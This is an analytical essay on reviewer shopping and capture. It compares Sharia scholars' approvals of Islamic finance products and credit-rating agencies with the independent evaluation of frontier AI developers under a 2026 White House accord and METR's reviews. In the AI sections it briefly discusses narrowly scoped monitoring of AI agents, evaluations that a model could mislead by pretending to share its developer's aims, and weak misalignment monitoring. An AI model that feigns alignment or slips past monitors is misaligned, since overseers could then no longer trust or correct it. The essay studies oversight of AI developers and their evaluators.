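If reviewers always agree, a firm gains nothing by asking a second one. But they can still all be wrong, and the 20% in the last column never falls. Five scholars who share a mistaken view will all approve the same bad product. The source of the agreement also matters, because either a common standard or a handful of scholars sitting on most of the boards would produce it.

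Requesting another opinion costs little compared with what an approval is worth. If reviewers are independent and *a* is 0.2, a firm needs five requests on average to get a bad product approved. If each opinion cost $50,000, the approval would cost about $250,000, or 0.25% of a $100 million sukuk.

Reviewer shopping harms buyers by making an approval less informative. Suppose half of all products are bad, and each reviewer approves 90% of good products and 20% of bad ones. If every firm asks one reviewer, an approved product has an 82% chance of being good. If every firm asks up to five and shows buyers only an approval, that chance falls to 60%, even though each reviewer is as accurate as before. That is not much better than the 50% chance buyers could assume without any review.

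Publishing all the verdicts reverses the effect. On the same assumptions, a buyer who learned that one reviewer had approved a product and four had refused would put the chance that it was good at about one in a thousand. If a firm had to convince all five, a bad product would get through about three times in ten thousand, but 41% of good products would also be rejected. Using several reviewers can therefore make a review much weaker or much stricter, depending on whether the firm may hide the refusals.

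### Honest differences between schools of law

Sunni Islam has four main schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and they disagree about some of the contracts that banks use. One is *bay' al-'inah*, in which a customer might buy an item from the bank on credit for $11,000 and immediately sell it back for $10,000 in cash. Shafi'i jurists have tended to accept this because each sale is valid in its outward form. Most jurists of the other schools reject it because the two sales together amount to a loan with interest. Malaysia, where the Shafi'i school predominates, allowed banks to use the contract for many years while most scholars in the Gulf opposed it.

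A Malaysian bank that offered the product with the approval of Malaysian scholars was following the law as its own community understood it. It had not chosen those scholars for this one answer, and it would also have had to accept their rulings where they were stricter. A Gulf bank would have been shopping if its own scholars had refused the product and it had then gone to Kuala Lumpur for an opinion on that contract alone, even if the fatwa it received matched the Malaysian bank's word for word.

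Muslim jurists identified the problem long before there were Islamic banks. They called it *tatabbu' al-rukhas*, the pursuit of concessions, which means taking the easiest ruling from each legal school in turn. Many condemned it, arguing that someone who does this follows his own wishes instead of the law.

Mixing rulings from different schools of law isn't proof of shopping, however. Modern Islamic finance relies on a Hanafi contract for goods not yet manufactured, and on the view of some Maliki jurists that certain promises are legally binding. Scholars combined these openly, gave reasons, and applied the result to every bank. Choosing among schools looks more suspicious when a bank does it product by product, after hearing an unwelcome answer, and without disclosing that answer.

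### Goldman Sachs's sukuk programme of 2011

In October 2011 Goldman Sachs registered a programme to issue up to $2 billion of sukuk. An entity created for the purpose would use investors' money to buy commodities and sell them to Goldman on credit. Goldman could then sell the commodities for cash, so the arrangement closely resembled tawarruq. A London advisory firm, Dar Al Istithmar, handled the Sharia approval, and the prospectus named several prominent scholars.

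Critics objected that Goldman might use the cash for ordinary interest-based business. They also pointed out that the certificates, which represented a debt Goldman owed, would be listed on the Irish Stock Exchange. Most scholars forbid trading debt for more or less than its face value. Some of the scholars named in the prospectus then told reporters that they had not reviewed it. The advisory firm defended the structure. Goldman sold nothing under the programme. In 2014 it issued $500 million of sukuk with a different structure, and investors bought them readily.

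There is little public evidence that the programme was a case of fatwa shopping, though commentators have often cited it as one. Nobody has shown that Goldman approached other scholars and was refused, or that it picked its adviser for leniency. Tawarruq was already so contested that any adviser's approval would have drawn criticism. The episode does show that an issuer can use scholars' names to reassure investors before all of those scholars have studied the deal. It is therefore a better example of an issuer presenting its reviewers misleadingly than of one searching for a lenient reviewer.

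The controversy may also have protected buyers, since the prospectus was public and critics could critique it in detail. But the European debt crisis made late 2011 a bad time for any bank to borrow, so it's hard to say how much the criticism contributed to the failure to issue.

### Dana Gas and Investment Dar

Dana Gas, an energy company based in Sharjah, United Arab Emirates, owed investors about $700 million on sukuk that fell due in October 2017. In June of that year, it announced that the certificates did not comply with Sharia and were therefore unlawful in the UAE. It cited legal advice and attributed the change to developments in Islamic financial instruments and their interpretation. The company proposed that investors swap their certificates for new ones that paid less than half as much.

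The certificates used a *mudaraba*, in which investors put up money, a manager runs the business, and the two sides share the profit while the investors bear any financial loss. Dana Gas had also promised to buy the certificates back at face value, which removed much of the investors' risk. Scholars approved the certificates in 2013, although AAOIFI's scholars had objected to such promises in 2008. The main religious objection was therefore nine years old when the company announced that interpretation had changed.

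Dana Gas wanted a failing verdict. Firms usually shop for a lenient reviewer, but a firm that owes money under a contract can gain from a strict opinion that voids it. The timing and the proposed swap suggest that the company adopted the strict view because it was useful. The strict view could still be right, and many disinterested scholars held it. There is no public evidence that Dana Gas consulted one scholar after another until it found the answer it needed.

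In November 2017 the English High Court held that the promise to buy back the certificates was enforceable. English law governed the promise, and the judge found it binding whether or not the underlying mudaraba was lawful in the UAE, so he did not have to decide whether the certificates complied with Sharia. The company and its investors agreed on a restructuring the following year.

In a similar but smaller case, The Investment Dar refused to pay Blom Developments Bank. Under their contract, a *wakala* (agency arrangement), The Investment Dar would invest on the bank's behalf and promised it a fixed return. The company argued that this return was really interest, and that it had never had the power to sign the contract because its constitution barred it from business that broke Sharia.

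The Investment Dar rejected its own Sharia board's approval without needing a new reviewer, arguing in court that the deposit broke Sharia. The court only sent that argument to trial, so the case does not establish that it did. The dispute was mainly about the promised profit, because a company that takes money under a void contract generally has to return it.

Neither company clearly changed reviewers, but both tried to avoid being held to a verdict once it became expensive. A Sharia board's ruling binds the bank's staff while the product is on sale, and investors might assume that it also binds the firm when payment is due. These cases suggest that investors should rely on the contract and the governing law for that protection, not on the ruling.

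### What credit ratings show about shopping

To measure fatwa shopping, a researcher would need to know how many scholars each bank approached and what they answered. Banks publish approvals but not refusals. A refusal may never be written down, since a scholar can signal doubts in a telephone call before anyone asks for a formal ruling. If the bank then revises the contract before taking it to a second scholar, that scholar's approval doesn't contradict the first scholar's doubts.

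A credit rating agency grades the risk that a borrower will fail to repay, and the borrower usually pays the agency. Credit ratings are easier to study because the agencies use similar scales and have graded thousands of securities, and later defaults show which grades were too generous. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling mortgage securities could shop for grades at very little cost, because it could show a deal to several agencies, hear what grade each was likely to give, and pay only the agencies it hired.

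Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, built a model in which every agency is honest. Each agency's grade equals the security's true quality plus a random error, and the errors average zero. The issuer sees the grades and publishes the best, and investors don't correct for the selection, so published grades are too high on average. Shopping achieves little for simple securities, because the agencies' errors are small and their grades nearly match, but for complex ones the grades spread out and the best can be far too high.

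If rating agencies' errors follow a normal distribution, the best of three grades is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. Suppose agencies typically err by a fifth of a notch on a simple bond, where a notch is one step on the rating scale. Picking the best of three grades then raises the rating by about 0.17 of a notch, which hardly matters. On a complex security where they typically err by two notches, it raises the rating by about 1.7 notches. Sharia rulings on novel products and judgements about new AI models are probably closer to the complex case, because reviewers have few settled precedents for either.

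The evidence from actual ratings is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, studied structured securities, which banks make by pooling loans and selling the pool in slices of differing risk. Moody's, one of the main agencies, downgraded about 36,000 slices in 2007 and 2008, and nearly a third of them had carried the top grade. Slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded than slices rated by several. Shopping would produce that pattern, because an issuer with one good grade and two poor ones would publish only the good one.

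Kronlund (2020), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, found signs of ratings shopping in ordinary company bonds too. He estimated how generous each agency tended to be towards each company. New bonds were more likely to carry ratings from the agencies that favoured the issuer, and issuers often delayed less favourable ratings until after the sale. Investors partly adjusted for this by demanding higher interest on the bonds with inflated ratings. A depositor at an Islamic bank would find it much harder to make that adjustment than a professional bond buyer does.

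Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, got the opposite result for collateralized debt obligations, which are securities built from other debts. Top-rated slices with grades from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a grade from only one. If shopping alone explained the ratings, the double-rated slices should have been safer. They concluded that agencies had relaxed their judgements to match a more lenient competitor, a practice they called catering. Griffin and Tang had earlier examined 916 of these securities and found that, before April 2007, 91.2% of those with the top grade met only the agency's own default standard for the grade below.

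The two explanations call for different remedies. Disclosing refused ratings would expose an issuer that shopped, but it would do little about agencies that had all lowered their standards together. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main agencies that was meant to curb shopping. For certain mortgage securities, the agencies would charge for preliminary reviews even if the issuer then hired another agency, and they would disclose which deals they had reviewed.

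American rules also make it harder for a company to change auditors quietly. A listed company that changes its auditor must disclose the change within four business days and report any recent disagreements with the old auditor. The departing auditor then states in a public letter whether it agrees with the company's account. Bank customers would learn a good deal from a similar letter whenever a scholar left a Sharia board.

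### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The two-page accord sets out four layers of control. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

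*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026), which quotes much of the accord, reports that each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that these controls work. The company must then partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended." An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives the reports. The signatories added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later.

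The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or evaluator, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai points out that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments that differ greatly in rigour. Unlike the audit committees that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires, the accord's board committee has no duty to hire the auditor, so managers could choose who reviews their own controls.

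A company can also narrow the audit's scope, because an auditor who asks whether controls operate as intended is checking them against the company's own intentions. If a company designed its monitoring to cover only some of its AI agents, and the monitoring did cover those agents, the auditor could truthfully report success while the others went unmonitored. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's findings or disclose a change of auditor.

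In early December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. By December 31, 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for its board committee to meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

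These dates put the auditor's hiring up to a month before the standards the auditor would presumably check. A company could usefully spend that month having the auditor criticise weak drafts, but it could also negotiate the auditor's scope before any fixed standard existed to compare it with. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, which describes the job as being "to monitor model safety." That sounds broader than checking whether controls operate as intended, and a company could reasonably claim to be following either wording.

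Careful auditors have their own reason to want firmer rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible audit market protects them from competitors who undercut them. If one firm quotes for three months of testing and another for three weeks of interviews, and both reports satisfy the accord, the careful firm will lose clients or do less testing. Licensing auditors would be one response.

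### Who would count as independent

On September 18, eleven days before the signing, the AI Evaluator Forum, which includes METR, published an open letter with its own conditions. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It says developers should not own or govern an evaluator, or have other significant business with it. It also says developers should embed several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.

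The request for several evaluators with public disagreements addresses the problem shown by the arithmetic above. Adding evaluators makes a false all-clear less likely if all of them may report, but more likely if the developer alone decides which ones to mention.

Besides METR and Accenture, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, and by October it was in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent and to have expertise, including an understanding of how tests can mislead, as when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Anthropic wrote these criteria and then used them to choose evaluators.

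Whether Accenture counts as independent depends on the definition. Its Claude business would make it hard to meet the forum's condition about other commercial ties, but it could argue that its size keeps it within Anthropic's rule against dependence. The accord has no test of independence. The forum's members also have an interest in the definition, since a ban on commercial ties would rule out large consulting firms that compete with them for the work.

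### No documented case among AI developers

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a frontier developer shopping for an evaluator in any of the five forms. No evaluator has publicly said that a developer dropped it for a critical finding, and no leaked file has shown a developer collecting several assessments and publishing the most favorable one. This absence is weak evidence that shopping is rare, because contracts are confidential, the field is small, and an evaluator that hopes to test the next model has little reason to complain about being dropped from the last one. Developers also control the timing and depth of outside work, so they have the opportunity to shop.

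Some recent practice works against reviewer shopping. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research, and published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text. Each review has an appendix on how the two versions differ. A developer that wanted only the more favourable version made public would have needed METR to withhold the other.

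For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR applied one process to four developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than it had in earlier work. Using the same reviewer for several companies reduces the opportunity for shopping, because none of them can choose a more lenient reviewer within the exercise. METR also wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's summary, the companies could decide what non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public report. Participation was voluntary, though, and a developer that expected a poor assessment could have declined without explaining why.

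## Capture: when a reviewer's judgement tilts towards the client

Capture is a lasting shift in a reviewer's judgement towards the interests of those it reviews. It differs from fatwa shopping, in which a bank chooses among scholars without changing their opinions. A captured scholar might sincerely refuse a product in his first year on the board and sincerely approve the same product in his tenth.

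The idea of capture comes from the study of government agencies. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argued that industries tend to obtain the regulation that suits them by offering politicians votes and money. Later writers noticed that officials could also take on an industry's outlook without any bargain, by spending years among its people. This kind of capture is harder to detect because investigators have no bargain to uncover.

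### How to tell capture from honest agreement

A verdict that suits the client has several possible explanations, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Contact with the client shifted the reviewer's judgement | The reviewer became more lenient after the appointment |
| Shopping | The client picked a reviewer who already held the convenient view | The reviewer held the same view before the appointment |
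| Bribery | The client paid for a verdict the reviewer knew was wrong | Payments or messages tied to that verdict |
| Incompetence | The reviewer made mistakes | Errors that hurt the client as well as errors that help it |
| Honest agreement | The reviewer's reasons led to the verdict | Similar reviewers with no tie to the client agree |

Incompetence can look like capture when the client chooses which mistakes to challenge. A bank will contest a wrong refusal but keep quiet about a wrong approval, so after a few years nearly all the uncorrected mistakes of a merely careless scholar favour the bank.

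Honest agreement is the hardest explanation to rule out. The best evidence would come from following the same scholars over time. Suppose 40% of a group accept a disputed contract before they join bank boards and 70% accept it five years later, while acceptance among similar scholars who never join a board rises from 40% to 55% over the same period. General opinion then accounts for 15 points of the 30-point rise, and board service for the other 15.

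Even those 15 points might reflect learning, since scholars learn how banks work by serving on their boards. A researcher could separate learning from capture by looking at cases where the same principle costs the client money. A scholar who has learned to respect the outward form of contracts should also hold a bank to that form when the bank wants to escape it. No published study appears to have tested Sharia scholars this way.

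### Four channels of capture

The most obvious cause of capture is repeat business. A scholar with a two-year term has a reason to avoid annoying the directors if he wants to be reappointed. He may keep favouring the client even when he is no longer thinking about reappointment, because after approving ten similar products he would have to disown his earlier decisions to refuse the eleventh.

Reviewers also depend on the client for information. The bank's staff explain the product, pick out the difficult points and describe what would happen if the scholars refused. An experiment in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) suggests why this matters. Participants read the same file from a Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist wanted about $100,000, and earned a bonus if they accurately predicted the judge's award. Those on the motorcyclist's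 side predicted about $18,600 more than their opponents when they knew their side before reading, but only about $6,900 more when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side seems to have changed how they read the evidence, despite the bonus for accuracy.

Shared training and social circles influence a reviewer's judgement more slowly. People who studied together tend to find the same arguments reasonable. A reviewer who eats lunch with a firm's staff knows how hard they are trying and may find it awkward to accuse them of wrongdoing. Garas's survey of Gulf institutions is consistent with this influence. It linked conflicts of interest to scholars' relations with directors but found no link with pay.

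The hope of a later job can make a reviewer more lenient or stricter. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. Before the move, these analysts gave their future employers better ratings than other agencies did. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the American securities regulator who later left for private law firms had mostly pursued their cases harder. Law firms pay for proven skill, so being tough made these lawyers more attractive to hire. The qualities a future employer values therefore matter as much as whether the reviewer expects to move.

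### Organised tawarruq, step by step

Tawarruq is the most useful test of capture in Islamic finance because the boards' approvals of it conflict with a ruling by a senior council of jurists. In the older form, the customer buys goods on credit, takes possession of them and finds a buyer himself. In the organised form, the bank arranges everything. A customer who needs $10,000 buys copper on credit by signing a set of documents, including one that makes the bank his agent for selling it.

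| Step | Owner of the copper afterwards | Customer's net cash | Customer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank buys copper from one broker for $10,000 | The bank | $0 | $0 |
| The bank sells the copper to the customer for $11,000, due in a year | The customer | $0 | $11,000 |
| As the customer's agent, the bank sells the copper to another broker for $10,000 | The second broker | +$10,000 | $11,000 |
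| A year later, the customer pays the bank | No change | −$1,000 | $0 |

The first three steps can take minutes. The copper stays in its warehouse, and the customer never sees it.

Critics call this a disguised loan because everyone would end up in almost the same position without the copper. The bank would still hand over $10,000 and collect $11,000. In an ordinary sale, whoever owns the goods can lose money if the price falls. Here, the price of copper could halve that afternoon and the customer would still have $10,000 and owe $11,000. The copper's only real effect is to add the brokers' fee. If the brokers charged $50 for every $1 million of metal, their fee here would be 50 cents, which makes sense only if they take almost no risk.

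### The 2009 ruling and what banks did afterwards

In April 2009 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy met in Sharjah and ruled against organised tawarruq. It accepted the older form, in which a person buys goods on credit and sells them to a third party for cash, subject to the usual rules of sale. It objected to the bank and the customer arranging both sales together, whether by an explicit term, a tacit understanding or common custom. The jurists regarded this as a device for getting cash now in exchange for a larger debt later, and so as riba (prohibited interest). They also encouraged banks to set up funds for interest-free loans, so that people in need would not have to resort to tawarruq.

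The Academy's rulings do not bind banks, and many kept using tawarruq. In August 2009, four months after the ruling, Malaysia's stock exchange opened an electronic market where Islamic banks could trade palm oil for these transactions. Malaysia's national Sharia council continued to permit them. Over the following decade, tawarruq became the most common financing contract at Malaysian Islamic banks, which also use it to take deposits. Banks in the Gulf use it for personal finance and for managing their own cash, except in Oman, where the central bank prohibited the practice in its first rules for Islamic banks in 2012. Industry totals are unreliable because many banks record tawarruq under murabaha, the ordinary sale at a markup.

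The Islamic Fiqh Council of the Muslim World League, an older Saudi-based body, made the same distinction before the Academy did. It permitted tawarruq in 1998 but in 2003 rejected the organised version that banks were offering. Its jurists were willing to judge a sale by its outward form, so an objection to legal formalism cannot explain the second ruling.

### El-Gamal's charge

Mahmoud El-Gamal, an economist at Rice University, gave the best-known account of why boards approve such products. In *Islamic Finance* (2006), he described much of the industry as "Shari'a arbitrage." A bank starts with a conventional product that some Muslims will not buy, finds an old contract whose name and form it can use, and adds enough steps to reproduce the original cash flows. Customers pay more than they would for the conventional product. Lawyers collect fees for the extra documents, and scholars for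 certifying that the new label is accurate.

In El-Gamal's view, this work gives everyone who can certify the label a continuing income, and so an interest in keeping the rules about form rather than purpose. If scholars asked whether a product served the purpose of the ban on riba, such as protecting borrowers from ruinous debt, they might reject some certified products and accept some plain loans, and fewer people would then need to pay for the relabelling. He favoured mutual institutions, in which customers own the lender, as a better way to serve that purpose.

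The cash flows in the table support the first half of his charge, since organised tawarruq does reproduce a loan, but they cannot show that fees caused the approvals. Jurists were arguing over tawarruq centuries before banks paid reviewers. Many Hanbali jurists accepted it, but Ibn Taymiyya, a Hanbali jurist who died in 1328, rejected it because he thought, much as today's critics do, that it had all the harm of riba plus the cost of buying and selling the goods.

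### The scholars' reply

The scholars who approve tawarruq start from the Quran, which permits trade and forbids riba even though its opponents had said the two were alike. They conclude that an identical financial result is not enough to condemn a sale. A well-known report supports the same point. A man had been exchanging two measures of poor dates for one of good dates, which counts as riba, and the Prophet Muhammad told him to sell the poor dates and buy good ones with the money. He would end up with the same dates as he got by exchanging, but lawfully. On this view, critics who look only at the cash flows have to explain why that advice was sound.

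The form also matters because once the customer owes $11,000, the debt cannot grow. A conventional bank charging 10% interest would add about $550 if the borrower paid six months late. An Islamic bank that charged for lateness would normally have to give the money to charity. It could get round this by arranging a second tawarruq to pay off the first, which would raise the debt to $12,100 after another year, but many jurists forbid that.

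The argument from necessity concerns people who need cash. A customer can use murabaha to buy a car, but not to pay wages or refinance an interest-bearing debt. If the Islamic bank refuses, the customer will probably borrow at interest. The bank has a similar problem with its spare cash, because it cannot lend to other banks overnight as a conventional bank would. If each customer had to sell the copper himself, that would satisfy the older rule, but someone with no experience of metal markets might lose several hundred dollars.

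Defenders of gradual reform add that Islamic banks developed under tax, accounting and banking rules written for loans. A bank that shared its customers' business losses would face higher capital requirements and nervous depositors. Defenders also argue that a scholar who accepts an imperfect contract now can demand a better one later, just as the Quran prohibited wine in stages. Malaysian banks adopted tawarruq largely in place of bay' al-'inah, the sale and immediate buy-back between the same two parties. Most jurists elsewhere considered bay' al-'inah worse, so the growth of tawarruq in Malaysia may be a sign of reform.

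The argument from public benefit is that a scholar who resigns in protest helps nobody. The bank would replace him, and Muslims who avoid interest would lose a reviewer who cared about the details. Paid scholars have also criticised the industry in public, as Taqi Usmani did over sukuk.

These arguments could easily persuade someone with no fee at stake, but they have limits that can be tested. Necessity would justify tawarruq for people without a reasonable alternative, and perhaps for a bank's overnight cash, but it is a poor reason to use tawarruq for a customer who wants a car that the bank could buy and resell. If tawarruq is part of a gradual reform, the conditions on its use should tighten and its share of business should eventually fall. Except where it replaced something worse, tawarruq's spread across ordinary lending and deposits fits these limits badly.

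Some of the pressure on scholars comes from sources other than fees. In *Shariʿa Supervisory Boards and reform of the Islamic finance industry*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Al Lawati (2022) asked whether the boards could steer Islamic banks back to their founders' social aims, such as a fairer distribution of rewards. He concluded that they lack the authority, because shareholders, regulators and disagreements among scholars restrict what they can do. He also found that reasoning from the public interest gives boards little power to impose social goals. If he is right, scholars can use the public interest to approve a product the bank wants much more easily than to require one it does not want. Such a board's verdicts would favour the bank even if every member were incorruptible.

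The record on tawarruq is consistent with capture, but shopping and honest agreement could also explain much of it. Banks can appoint scholars who already accept the contract, and some jurists on the Academy's side may know little about running a bank. The strongest evidence for capture is the narrow point on which the two fiqh councils agreed. Both accepted tawarruq in principle but rejected the bank's management of both sales, the feature that makes it a convenient mass product.

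### Friends, former colleagues and job offers in AI evaluation

AI evaluators have published little that resembles a fatwa, so critics have examined their relationships instead, such as the friendships METR has disclosed between its staff and AI company employees. Bak-Coleman traced careers across the field and found, for instance, that the chief executive of Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, had been OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and then directed the AI programme at a philanthropic organisation.

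In early December, Bak-Coleman (2026) turned to the forum's own independence standard, AEF-1, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He points out that evaluators use its checklist to state whether their staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. His examples include a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's report on four developers, including OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job.

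Another of his examples is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns a stake, the forum's standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule Goodfire out. Any resulting bias would presumably run against OpenAI, the company under review. Likewise, a former employee may resent the company rather than feel loyal to it. Readers have reason to ask about these ties, but cannot tell from them which way a judgement would lean.

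The same uncertainty surrounds the evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, many of whose members regard advanced AI as a grave danger. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some evaluators had come under attack for these links. An evaluator with close ties to the movement might trust Anthropic's safety staff too readily, since many of them share its concerns, or it might exaggerate the danger. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, warn of both industry capture and ideological capture. They blame the field's reliance on the goodwill of a few companies, which largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work and what the public learns. Their own organisations also work on evaluation, and they would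 like more of it to cover everyday uses of AI.

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 included a direct example of the employment channel. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Bak-Coleman is right that the checklist missed the problem, but METR's readers still learned of it.

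### What METR criticised at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic have been mixed, whereas we would expect gentle ones if dependence on access had captured it. In March 2026, METR found that Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 generally represented the evidence clearly (METR, 2026). In May, it found that another Anthropic report, on AI's ability to automate research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the survey's sample size, wording and framing made the answers weak evidence about risk.

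The criticism in October went further. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version.

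Anthropic could have vetoed this review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. Before publication, the reviewers made small corrections after hearing from the company but changed none of their conclusions. The review was fairly light, based only on Anthropic's internal report, and took place before METR had access to the company's offices under the October arrangement.

The November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took more effort. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating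 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evidence appears to have changed their minds.

Anthropic may not have disliked the headline figure, since rapid progress can attract investors and Dario Amodei had already argued in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors. The comparison with Anthropic's public statements was more awkward. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told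 readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic chose to redact evidence from the assessment, including estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and of what might slow the research down. METR listed these categories and said that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The cancellation stopped METR from reaching a conclusion on that question, but did not suppress an existing one.

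Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls it "evidence-laundering" when an assessor draws a public conclusion from private facts without disclosing them. He doesn't mean the term as an insult, since the method lets outsiders learn something from facts a company would never publish. But readers can't redo the reasoning, so the assessor's own leanings matter more. He adds that Redwood could survive losing its official relationships with developers, which puts it in an easier position than an evaluator whose main work requires them.

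### What a critical report proves

METR has described how its need for good relationships affects its work. In its report on four developers, METR said that it had let companies withdraw silently partway through, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment, though it stood by its conclusions. Any careful reviewer would drop weak and marginal claims, so these omissions would suggest capture only if METR would have kept equally weak claims that flattered a company. Its account does not show whether it would have.

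The reviews of Anthropic refute the strongest version of the case against voluntary access, that an evaluator who needs the client's permission will never criticise the client in public. How strongly they also suggest that an evaluator is independent depends on how often a captured one would publish criticism. Suppose an outsider starts with a 50% chance that an evaluator is captured, and an uncaptured evaluator would publish a critical report 60% of the time. If a captured evaluator would do so only 15% of the time, one critical report raises the chance that the evaluator is uncaptured to 80%. If a captured evaluator would do so 50% of the time, because mild criticism makes its approval more believable, the chance rises only to about 55%.

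Criticism is therefore better evidence of independence when it harms the client. METR's accusation that Anthropic's public wording understated the acceleration was specific and embarrassing, and a captured evaluator would probably have avoided it. But in both the October and November reviews of the August risk report, METR accepted the conclusion that catastrophic risk was low while criticising the reasons given for it. METR may have been right to accept it, since the models' limits were a good explanation for the low risk. METR has not yet had to tell a developer that a finished model was too dangerous to release, when the developer stood to lose billions of dollars and could end METR's access.

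The published reviews are also a selected sample, since developers choose whether to take part. METR tentatively planned to repeat its exercise with several developers in late 2026. The first report named Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so readers of a second report could at least see whether any of them was missing.

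## Shared reviewers: board interlocks and concentration

METR's report on four developers relied on one team's methods, so a mistake by that team could mislead the public about all four. When two firms share a reviewer, the link between them is called an interlock. Islamic banks have had interlocks for decades, and researchers have counted them.

Suppose three banks each have a board of two scholars.

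| Bank | Scholars |
|---|---|
| Bank A | Amir and Bilal |
| Bank B | Bilal and Kamal |
| Bank C | Kamal and Tariq |

Bilal links Bank A to Bank B, and Kamal links Bank B to Bank C. Banks A and C have no scholar in common, but an idea from Bank A could still reach Bank C in two steps if Bilal raised it at Bank B and Kamal passed it on. The four scholars hold six seats, an average of 1.5 each.

AAOIFI requires at least three scholars on a board, so interlocks are unavoidable when scholars are few. For example, if four scholars had to fill three boards of three, each board would leave out only one of them, so any two boards would share at least two members.

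### How many boards the busiest scholars sit on

Funds@Work, a German consulting firm, produced the best-known counts. Its first study, which covered the Gulf at the end of 2008, identified 121 scholars in 498 positions at 131 companies (Singh 2009, *Top Shariah scholars in GCC*). Ten of the scholars held 253 of the positions, just over half.

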